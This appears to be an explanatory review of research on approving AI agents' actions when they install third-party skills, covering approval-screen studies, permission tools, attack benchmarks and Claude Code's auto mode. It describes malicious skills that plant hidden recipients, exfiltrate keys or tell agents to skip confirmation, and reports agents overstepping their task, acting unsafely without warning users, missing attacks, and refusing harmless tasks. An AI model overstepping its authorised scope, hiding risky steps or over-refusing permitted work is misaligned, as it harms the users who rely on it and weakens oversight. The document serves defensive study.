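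People who have written rules may feel that they have already dealt with the danger. They may then see a prompt as proof that the assistant respects their wishes, and relax. Yan's experiment can't confirm this because participants weren't asked for their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so those with the weakest protection didn't notice that it was weaker.

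### Could the same rules protect against a malicious skill?

None of the 18 actions installed anything, and no attacker had written the prompts. The participants knew exactly what the assistant was about to do, whereas the owner of an agent installing a skill may see only the name of a setup script. They had also just answered questions about assistants that do things nobody asked for, which probably made them more alert. For these two reasons, the 60% block rate is probably too high for a skill installation. But the participants had none of their own money or messages at stake, and might guard a real bank account more carefully.

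Standing rules would protect the owner only if they covered installation. In the simulation, the agent took actions outside the four categories without asking her. Installing a skill fits none of these categories, so the agent could have installed invoice-fetch on her laptop even if she had answered "never" to all four.

Yan also built a working prototype, which is stricter and asks the user when no rule applies. It uses a language model to sort tools into categories based on their names, descriptions and expected inputs. In a simulation with ordinary tools, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which a malicious skill would probably have.

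## Do better approval screens or training improve the decision?

Yan's prompts described each action truthfully, but people still approved much of the overreach. A truthful description of the next step can leave out earlier steps that make it harmful. Researchers have tried adding those steps to the screen, offering more choices than "allow" and "deny", and teaching people what to look for. The evidence is strongest for adding information to the screen. The one classroom study about skills measured students' confidence, not their accuracy.

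### Four screens for the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the owner's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Sending the file would break the user's rule only because the agent had earlier copied the raw rows into it.

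The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and 20 people used each of four screens. Everyone judged 12 requests about email, shared documents and purchasing, half of them harmful. The screens differed in how much they showed:

- **Conventional prompt.** A short description of the action.
- **Exact action.** The description plus the details of the command, such as the file and the recipient.
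- **Log.** All of that, plus the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- **Ledger.** The same facts as the log, arranged around the outcome. The user's restriction comes first, word for word. A sentence directly above the buttons states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the events behind that sentence, and the user can open them. It doesn't say whether the transfer breaks the rule.

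| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with the added facts. Approval of harmful requests was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger.

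Both groups had the same facts, so comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of arrangement. Reviewers using the log have to work out that report.csv contains the forbidden rows, a connection the software makes for them in the ledger. The ledger also changes the order and highlights events, so the comparison can't show which of these features matters. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so arrangement probably helps but may have no effect. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and this result is slightly more certain. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

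### More discerning, or just more suspicious?

Wrongful refusals also rose with each fuller screen, from 10 of 120 legitimate requests to 17, so some of the improvement may come from people refusing more of everything. Sensitivity (d'), calculated for each group as a whole, rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the ledger, which means people became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. They also became much less inclined to approve, as the threshold (c) fell from about 0.75 to 0.19.

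The change in c is more certain than the change in d', at about four standard errors compared with slightly under two. These figures treat all the decisions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

This matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that the rates from the study hold. With the ledger, a user would approve two or three harmful requests instead of five or six, but would refuse about 140 legitimate ones instead of about 83. At roughly 17 extra seconds per request, the reviews would also take nearly five more hours in total. That tradeoff is poor for routine commands but much better for installing a skill, which happens rarely and has lasting effects.

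Hossain and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were and scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct decision, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better. It fell from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the ledger, which the researchers interpret as better-calibrated confidence. But the score also falls when people make fewer mistakes, and overall accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.8%. If everyone had always reported a confidence equal to their group's accuracy, the score would have fallen almost as much, from 0.216 to 0.155. The fuller screens led to better decisions, but there is little sign that people became better at knowing which of their decisions were wrong.

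The ledger did not help participants reject harmful requests that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. Skills can easily create these chains, since SKILL.md can call a script that installs a package that reads a key.

The sentence above the buttons also has to be true, as it was for the participants. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software behind the ledger recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it found 69 when the activity record was complete and 51 when part of it was missing. Records of what a skill does can also have gaps, for example when a script reads an environment variable. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may rely on a confident but wrong summary, and propose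 testing whether reviewers would catch one.

### Permissions with limits

Most approval prompts offer few choices. If the owner clicks "always allow" when her agent searches the sales folder, the agent may later search her whole home folder without asking, because the permission covers the search tool and not the folder. To prevent this, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that checks each request an agent makes to a tool through the Model Context Protocol (*Options, Not Clicks*).

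ConLeash groups requests by four features: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does (such as read, write, delete or run code). Together, these form a boundary. A new request *r* falls within an approved boundary *a* only if it is no broader on any feature:

r ⊑ a if and only if source(r) ⊑ source(a), destination(r) ⊑ destination(a), sensitivity(r) ⊑ sensitivity(a) and effects(r) ⊑ effects(a)

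The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". If the condition holds, the action goes ahead without a prompt. If the request is broader on even one feature, a prompt lets the user choose how much to permit, such as access to this file only or everything in its folder. Her choice becomes a boundary for later requests. She can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending non-project files to outsiders, and no later approval overrides them.

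In an automated test on 984 sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that crossed a boundary or broke a rule. No person made any of these decisions. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The test therefore mainly shows that the program applies its rules consistently, not whether the boundaries match what users want.

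The researchers also ran a study with 16 people, 13 of whom admitted to clicking "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. In four of the six tasks, the agent did more than the user asked. In one, it fixed a bug as requested but then read a secret key and changed the settings that load when a terminal opens. In another, it was asked to show the user some source code, then deleted files, downloaded from the internet and installed a package.

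Participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited version in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash approved 41.9% of tool calls based on an earlier decision, so participants weren't prompted for them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Participants also felt more comfortable that later actions would stay within what they had intended (a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 3).

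Li, Khabra and colleagues don't report how often participants refused the excessive actions under each system, so the study doesn't show that anyone judged requests better. They argue that the frequent use of "always allow" improved security because each permission had a limit. That is true compared with an unlimited permission. But with the ordinary buttons, 86.7% of decisions were single approvals or refusals, and even a limited lasting permission lets the agent do more than a single approval does. The more convincing benefit is that the user gets a new prompt when a request exceeds the limit.

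The participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret. An owner who wants such a rule to work should name the folder or the recipient.

ConLeash would offer less protection against a dishonest invoice-fetch, because its design assumes that the tools aren't malicious. It would also treat the setup script as one request to run code, and limiting that request doesn't limit what the code does once it starts. *SkillGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills, with the choices "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny". Approval for a session stops repeated prompts without letting the skill use more files or services. SkillGuard's evaluation allowed actions by default and involved no user decisions, so we don't know how people would use the choices.

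### A classroom exercise with harmless scripts

Training could help whatever the approval screen looks like, if people learn which parts of a skill can be dangerous. In spring 2026, Wen and colleagues ran an activity on judging skills with 12 senior undergraduates and 10 graduate students in two cybersecurity courses. The students imagined browsing a marketplace with three skills. Each skill did something useful and had a harmless script, so a student who reviewed only the code would find nothing wrong.

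| Skill | Use | Risk in the instructions or settings | A change that would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| rubric-reminder-agent | Remembers what an assignment requires | The agent adds reminders to SKILL.md, where they can act as instructions in later sessions | Save the reminders in another file |
| approval-shortcut-agent | Asks for fewer confirmations during routine maintenance | The setting `always: true` and an instruction to treat related actions as approved | List every action the agent may take without asking |
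| background-reminder-agent | Keeps to-do reminders active | The setting `persistence: true` keeps the agent running after the session | Let the user opt in, and set an end date |

A worksheet took the students through four steps:

1. **Scope.** Identify the parts of the skill and its purpose. For invoice-fetch, these would be SKILL.md, the setup script and adding up invoices.
2. **Evidence.** Read the instructions, settings and script to find out what the skill authorises the agent to do. In invoice-fetch, a sentence about correcting obvious errors would count as evidence, even if the script only reads.
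3. **Risk.** Explain how that authority could harm the user, given that the agent may act differently each time. It might "correct" an amount that was right.
4. **Recommendation.** Approve the skill, require changes or reject it.

To choose the middle option in the last step, students have to name the instruction or setting that needs to change, which makes them more precise. They should reject a skill only if no revision could remove the risk and keep the skill useful. For invoice-fetch, a student could require the author to delete the sentence about corrections. On the worksheet, students also explain what would be different if the user sent the skill's instructions once, as an ordinary request. This draws their attention to how long an installed skill stays in effect.

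Students had to inspect the skill themselves and write down a recommendation before they ran a scanner called Agent Audit. They then revised their answers and compared them in small groups. Some used the scanner's finding to question their judgement, but others only copied it down. The scanner found exactly one problem in each skill, the one the teachers had planted, so students could overestimate scanners, which disagree far more on real skills.

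Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the activity. Their average confidence rose on all four questions, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Students' confidence that they could... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apply an audit workflow to a skill | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Identify relevant evidence | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Explain security concerns using evidence | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Decide what should happen before installation | 3.3 | 4.4 |

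These numbers measure how capable the students felt, not how accurately they judged. Wen and colleagues didn't collect the worksheets as research data, so nobody knows how many recommendations were right or whether the scanner improved them. There was no comparison group. Because all three skills contained a risk, the activity also couldn't identify students who would demand changes even to a safe skill.

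Greater confidence could do harm if accuracy stays the same, because people may check less. In earlier research cited by Hossain and colleagues, a new display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also gave them false confidence.

The students' written answers are better evidence that something changed. Before the activity, seven of the 11 would have relied on other people's judgement, such as reviews or the software's origin, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six wrote that they would check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. One noted that the code can be harmless "while the skill instructions define dangerous behavior the code never touches". But the students had just heard this in class, and it is unknown whether they would remember it when they wanted a skill for their own work. Wen and colleagues plan a larger study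 that tests students on unfamiliar skills.

### Advice for people who don't read code

The students could all read a script, which the owner of the accounting firm probably can't. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) offer seven steps in plain language and a printable reference card, but they haven't tested the advice with users. They advise against installing an add-on if it requests access it doesn't need, its description is unclear or exaggerated, or its developer has no familiar name or earlier work.

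The first check, whether a skill requests more access than its task needs, is the most useful, and the example of a kitchen timer that requests camera access is easy to remember. But it can't distinguish the two copies of invoice-fetch, since both need the accounting key. The second, looking for poor documentation, would have missed the ClawHavoc skills, which had long, professional manuals. The third, trusting only known publishers, helps only if the owner can trace the name to its real holder, and it also rules out honest newcomers.

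Some of the other advice needs qualifying too. Zheng and colleagues tell users to install only from ClawHub, but the ClawHavoc skills were hosted there. They recommend a scanner called Skill Vetter, but it is itself a ClawHub skill, so users have to trust one third-party skill to check the others. They also recommend keeping keys in environment variables, which is safer than pasting them into a chat but doesn't hide them from a malicious script.

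The owner's best precautions work even if she misjudges the skill. If she runs the agent under a separate, standard user account, a bad skill can't open the tax folder in her own account. If she replaces her keys every few months, and immediately when she suspects a problem, a stolen key stops working. The separate account wouldn't protect the accounting key, because the agent needs it, so she still has to decide whether to approve invoice-fetch.

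### A better prompt for invoice-fetch

When the agent sets up invoice-fetch, the owner might see only this, with buttons for "Allow" and "Deny":

`Run: bash invoice-fetch/setup.sh`

The middle column of the table shows the prompt rewritten for an honest copy of the skill. The details are invented, and nobody has tested the complete prompt. The last column shows which parts the studies support and which are inference.

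| Part | Text of the prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request | You asked: "Add up last month's invoices." | Supported as part of the log and ledger screens, but not tested alone |
| Action | Install invoice-fetch, version 1.4, and run its setup script. | Some support: people approved fewer harmful requests when they saw the exact action |
| Source | ClawHub. The publisher has no confirmed link to your accounting service. | Inference from attacks that used borrowed names |
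| Packages | One PDF library, version 5.1, from PyPI, and two packages that it needs. | Inference |
| Key | ACCOUNTING_API_KEY, which can read and change the records of three firms. | Inference |
| Destination | Your accounting service, and PyPI during setup. All other connections are off. | Partly supported: the exact-action screen named recipients and ConLeash limited them, but neither study covered a script's own connections |
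| Consequence | This skill could change three firms' invoices. Your request only needs to read one firm's. | Weakly supported: the ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain |
| Duration | The skill stays until you remove it. The key works until you revoke it. | Inference: ConLeash users accepted limited lasting permissions, but it has no time limits |
| Undo | Remove the skill and its three packages, then revoke the key. You can't recall data already sent. | Inference, in line with what practitioners say they want |
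| Unknown | Nobody has reviewed this version of the script. | Inference: the ledger's design shows gaps in the evidence, but the study didn't test this separately |
| Choices | Continue with a read-only key for one firm; continue with the current key; don't install. | Partly supported: people preferred ConLeash's limited choices, but the study didn't measure better decisions |

The supporting evidence comes from requests about files, messages and commands, not from installing skills. What practitioners told Salerno and colleagues also supports the request and undo lines. They care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can reverse it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. But people won't necessarily use information well just because they like it.

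An approval prompt is useful only if its contents come from someone other than the skill's author. A malicious author would describe a skill just as an honest one does, so a prompt that copied SKILL.md wouldn't help the user tell them apart. Honest authors also leave out a lot. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skills for wording that would help a reader know what to expect. About half (51.4%) mentioned limits, 19.0% gave an example, and only 2.3% covered inputs, outputs, limits and an example. These are approximate counts of phrases and don't measure readers' understanding.

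The program that runs the agent would therefore have to collect most of the facts itself. For packages, it would need to determine the exact versions before asking for approval, then install only those. Skill authors rarely specify every version themselves. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with dependencies had at least one without a fixed version.

The destination is harder to determine, because no program can reliably predict every address that a stranger's code will contact. But the computer can block any address that the prompt doesn't list, so the owner doesn't have to trust the author's list. If the dishonest copy tried to send her key to its "analytics" address, the connection would fail, or she would get a second prompt naming an address that has nothing to do with invoices. She would be much more likely to refuse that prompt than the first one. Blocking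 isn't a complete defence, because a thief could still try to misuse an allowed destination.

The undo line also has to match what the product can do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it, and an old session still had access when they reopened it. Of 21 permission systems that researchers had proposed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

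An eleven-line prompt is a lot to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the two fullest screens took participants at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, and they rated both as considerably more work than it. If the owner saw a prompt this long for every command, she would probably soon stop reading it. It makes more sense to show it once, at installation, and again only if the skill changes or tries to go beyond what she approved.

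## Can the decision be left to the agent?

Most of the facts in that eleven-line prompt come from files that the agent could read for the owner. It can read every script in invoice-fetch within seconds, including the ones she can't follow, and it doesn't get tired. In a trial by Anthropic, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the share blocked by an automatic check stayed the same throughout.

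A language model can also be good at spotting a malicious skill when that is its only job. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, read the skill files for 91 tasks with an attack in them and 50 without. It flagged 80 of the 91 and only 2 of the 50. They then had the same model carry out the 91 tasks as an agent, with the malicious skills installed. Running inside Codex, it explicitly blocked 2 attacks and carried out 64.

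The comparison somewhat favors the reviewer, because the researchers who wrote its prompt also built most of the attacks, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. A reviewing model gets SKILL.md as a document to assess, while a working agent gets it as guidance for its task, so the instructions the agent should question also influence what it treats as normal. The agent may also run a script without reading the code. The owner may see only the agent's final message, and an agent that mistook a harmful step for routine setup has no reason to mention it.

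### Ordinary tasks with a malicious skill

Ten of AgentTrap's 91 malicious tasks use popular skills from ClawHub that were already malicious or unsafe. For the other 81, the researchers added an attack to widely used harmless skills. The user's request is always innocent. In one task, the user asks for a short status email, and a template in the skill adds a hidden recipient. In another, the user wants a recording transcribed, and the skill's script sends part of the transcript to an outside address.

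The agents worked in a sandbox with fake credentials and fake network destinations. For each task, the researchers defined in advance what counted as a successful attack, such as the hidden recipient appearing in the outgoing message. They used such direct evidence where they could. Where the outcome depended on the meaning of a text, GPT-5.4-mini judged the record of the run and had to cite passages from it.

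*AgentTrap* appeared in May 2026 and covers eight models from that spring or earlier. In some runs the model had only a minimal set of tools, and in others it ran inside a full agent program. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and setting | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Attack not reached, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, minimal tools | 17 of 91 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
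| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Kimi K2.6, minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

Attack success rates across the study ranged from 19% (17 of 91) to 82% (75 of 91). Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that blocked a large share of the attacks. It also refused 5 of the 50 harmless tasks when it had only minimal tools, but none in Claude Code.

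Sonnet blocked 30 attacks with minimal tools and 56 in Claude Code, but the number of successful attacks also nearly doubled. Among runs in which the attack either succeeded or was blocked, Sonnet blocked 64% with minimal tools and 63% in Claude Code. Claude Code seems to have exposed the model to more attacks without making it any better at recognising them, although Zhuang and colleagues describe the rise in blocked attacks as a more active defence.

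Agents did best against hidden messages and instructions planted in a document. They did worst when the attack changed system settings, wrote to configuration files or connected the agent to an outside service. Legitimate skills also do these things during setup, so the harmful step looks like a normal part of it.

The researchers also gave Sonnet the stored preferences of an impatient developer, who wanted no confirmation questions and told the agent to install tools with `curl | bash`. Sonnet then blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. Zhuang and colleagues treat the drop in blocked attacks as direct evidence that a user's standing preferences affect security. That is plausible, but differences this small could be due to chance.

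### Did the agents warn the user?

If an agent does something risky and tells the owner, she at least has a chance to revoke her key. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) recorded both what agents did and what they told the user. All 263 of its skills came unmodified from public registries, unlike most of AgentTrap's attacks. The researchers collected 175,891 English-language skills up to March 2026, narrowed them down with a rule-based scanner and language models, and had human experts review those that remained. In the final set, 139 skills are plainly malicious. The other 124 are risky in context, meaning their behaviour would be fine if the user had authorised it. One of these organises internal documents into a guide and then sends them to an outside service.

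Each skill came with a harmless task, a workspace and a sandbox. In the sandbox, stand-ins for outside services logged every attempt to use them. An attempt counted as unsafe even if the sandbox stopped it. A language model then judged from the logs and the final response whether the agent had taken the dangerous step, warned the user and finished the task. The study covers 15 pairings of a model with Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), in versions from around March 2026.

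| Model and program | Took the risk without warning | Warned, but took it | Warned and gave up the task | Warned and finished safely | Avoided it silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 14.1% | 3.0% | 21.7% | 53.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 12.6% | 5.3% | 38.4% | 36.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 16.7% | 2.7% | 0% | 73.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 17.9% | 2.7% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
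| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 48.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 15.6% | 26.2% |

(Every row except GPT-5.4's falls short of 100% because some runs failed for technical reasons.)

Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 17.1% of runs, the lowest rate in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 52.9%, the highest. The better agents usually warned the user and finished the task another way, which is what the owner would want. But across the 15 pairings, only 7% to 30% of unsafe runs included a warning, and some of those warnings came after the damage. An owner who sees no warning therefore learns little about whether that run was safe.

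Haiku's row shows a different problem. In 28% of runs, Haiku avoided the danger without mentioning it, and may not have noticed it. The user keeps the skill and may face the same danger next time.

The average rate of unsafe action by agents rose from 22.0% for plainly malicious skills to 35.6% for context-dependent ones. For skills that collect sensitive data, it rose from 12.8% to 54.8%. An agent can recognise theft fairly well, but it often can't tell whether a particular user would want a skill to read particular data. It may therefore misjudge the honest invoice-fetch with its full-access key, because only the owner knows that the task concerns one firm and not three.

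Some skills tried to change how the agent makes decisions, for example by telling it to trust certain sources or skip confirmation. This targets the same judgement the agent needs to recognise the attack. Agents followed these instructions in about half of the runs and told the user about the risk in only 19%.

These percentages probably describe favourable conditions, because every agent received a note that put the user's goals above the skill's instructions and said that users may not know about hidden risks. The scores also depend on the judge. The researchers had two other models judge some of the context-dependent runs again. These models agreed with the original judge in 89% and 78.5% of cases on whether the agent had acted dangerously, and less often on whether it had warned anyone.

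Liu, Hui and colleagues also tried a defensive skill that lists the kinds of attack to watch for. It made little difference when the agent could choose whether to open it, since an agent that hasn't noticed a danger has no reason to look. Loading it in advance cut Haiku 4.5's unsafe actions from 20.5% to 7.2%, but Haiku then refused 60% of a separate set of harmless tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 17.5% of the harmless tasks, and its unsafe actions fell from 32.3% to 14.5%. The researchers based the defensive skill on their own list of attack types, so it might be less effective against new types.

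### Newer models

Results from later in 2026 differ even more between models. In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw on 450 tasks. The attacks came through nine routes, only one of which was skills. They succeeded in 4.4% of runs with Claude Opus 5, 49.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.8% with an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Success rates varied much less between agent programs than between models.

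Opus 5's result is a large improvement, but part of that improvement comes from refusing tasks. Kuang and colleagues report that its safety mechanisms often stopped or refused risky operations. The model completed 73% of the users' legitimate tasks in Claude Code, but only 27% in Codex and 30% in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, it also failed to stop any of the ten attacks that used web content to make the agent delete or corrupt something important.

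The researchers refined these attacks and kept only those that worked in at least two of three trial runs, so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often an ordinary malicious skill would succeed.

### A second model that checks each action

With automatic approval, the agent proposes an action and a second model allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for most individual and team plans since August 2026, works this way. The description below is based on Anthropic's engineering post from March.

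Many actions never reach the second model. The agent is always allowed to read and search files, and to edit those inside the project folder. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption for file operations in a later version. Anthropic allows edits in the project folder because developers can review and reverse them with version control, software that records every change. The owner of a small firm probably doesn't use version control, so a skill could alter an invoice spreadsheet in her project folder without any review.

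The reviewing model checks shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer. A fast first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about it and makes the final decision. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that would let every Python program run unchecked.

The reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into anything, and it doesn't see the contents of files or web pages, where an attacker's instructions usually are. If a file tells the agent to post a set of passwords to some address "for validation", the reviewing model never reads that sentence. It sees the attempt to post the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. (A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt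 to take control.)

The same limitation makes a skill's scripts hard to judge. When the agent writes a script itself, the text is part of a recorded action, and the reviewing model can assess it. But because the setup script in invoice-fetch was downloaded, the reviewing model would probably see only `bash invoice-fetch/setup.sh`, going by Anthropic's description. It could still block the command because the code comes from a stranger, but it could not judge what the code does, so the honest and dishonest copies would look the same to it.

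More than twenty default rules say what to block. Several match the three signs:

- running code copied from outside repositories
- searching stored credentials for a key that works
- sending data to a service the user never specified
- installing something that keeps running, or changing the agent's own permissions

One exception allows packages that the project already lists as its own. The PDF library in invoice-fetch wouldn't qualify on a first installation.

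After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. By August, Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the reviewing model is designed never to approve, including sending secrets to outsiders.

### How often is auto mode wrong?

The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's March post. The fourth is from August, after Apollo Research attacked the system and Anthropic strengthened it.

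| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in sessions by Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | Missed | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's invented attacks | Missed | 7%, down from 12% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure for overreach. It is based on only 52 actions, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

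besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of this weakness. The testers wrote tasks in which an authorised target sat next to a similar, unauthorised one. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the missed actions were of a kind that skips the reviewing model, but the model also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% figure is not an estimate of everyday performance, but it suggests that a second model can't reliably infer a limit the user never stated.

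Auto mode looks much better against planted instructions, but in one test nearly all of the resistance came from the Claude models themselves. The firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on the models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded. The attacks didn't come from installed skills.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

Suppose first that the user decides everything. She knows things that no model has access to, such as which clients she does bookkeeping for. But she may get to make fewer decisions than she expects. Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill requires no approval from her beyond copying a folder. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) notes that her "always allow" rules then apply to the skill's commands too.

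Users approve nearly all the prompts they see. In Anthropic's trial, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own computers and had nothing to lose, so people using their own may do better. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

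Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have based the choice on the work they were doing.

If the agent decides everything, the owner saves the most time but depends entirely on which model she uses. Even the best agents in OpenSkillRisk acted unsafely in about one run in six, mostly without telling anyone. An agent can also do more than the user authorized when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions when the task stated what the user consented to, but took them in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. Adding "only read the invoices, don't change anything" to a request takes a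 few seconds and may prevent some of this, but it won't stop a script that makes changes anyway.

In the third division, the agent runs routine steps automatically, and the user decides whether to allow new code, new secrets and new destinations. The agent could read invoices and add them up without asking. The owner would decide whether to run the setup script, whether the skill may use her accounting key, and whether it may contact an address it hasn't used before.

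*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement already in use, in a system where agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, the agents can edit files in the user's working folders without asking. They always need approval to change the user's other files, because one of those files could alter the agent's own permissions. They also need approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but it doesn't show that people decide better under it.

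In Yan's experiment, the closest to this question, people who saw only the ten prompts that a model had forwarded spent less time but blocked no more overreach than people who saw all eighteen. Anthropic's trial had a similar result, with fresh testers still missing more than four in five dangerous commands. They also added almost nothing to the automatic check, catching only 6 commands that it had allowed.

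However, those commands were obviously dangerous, and a machine could recognise them without knowing the user. The case for the third division depends on questions a machine can't answer, such as whether an "analytics" address belongs to anyone the user deals with. It therefore makes sense to let the automatic check block what is plainly dangerous, and to ask the user only the questions that depend on what she knows. No experiment seems to have tested that combination on skills.

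The third division also has a gap that better prompts wouldn't close. If the instructions in invoice-fetch include correcting obvious errors in the records, the agent does so with a key and a service the owner has already approved, so she gets no prompt. A read-only key would still prevent the changes.
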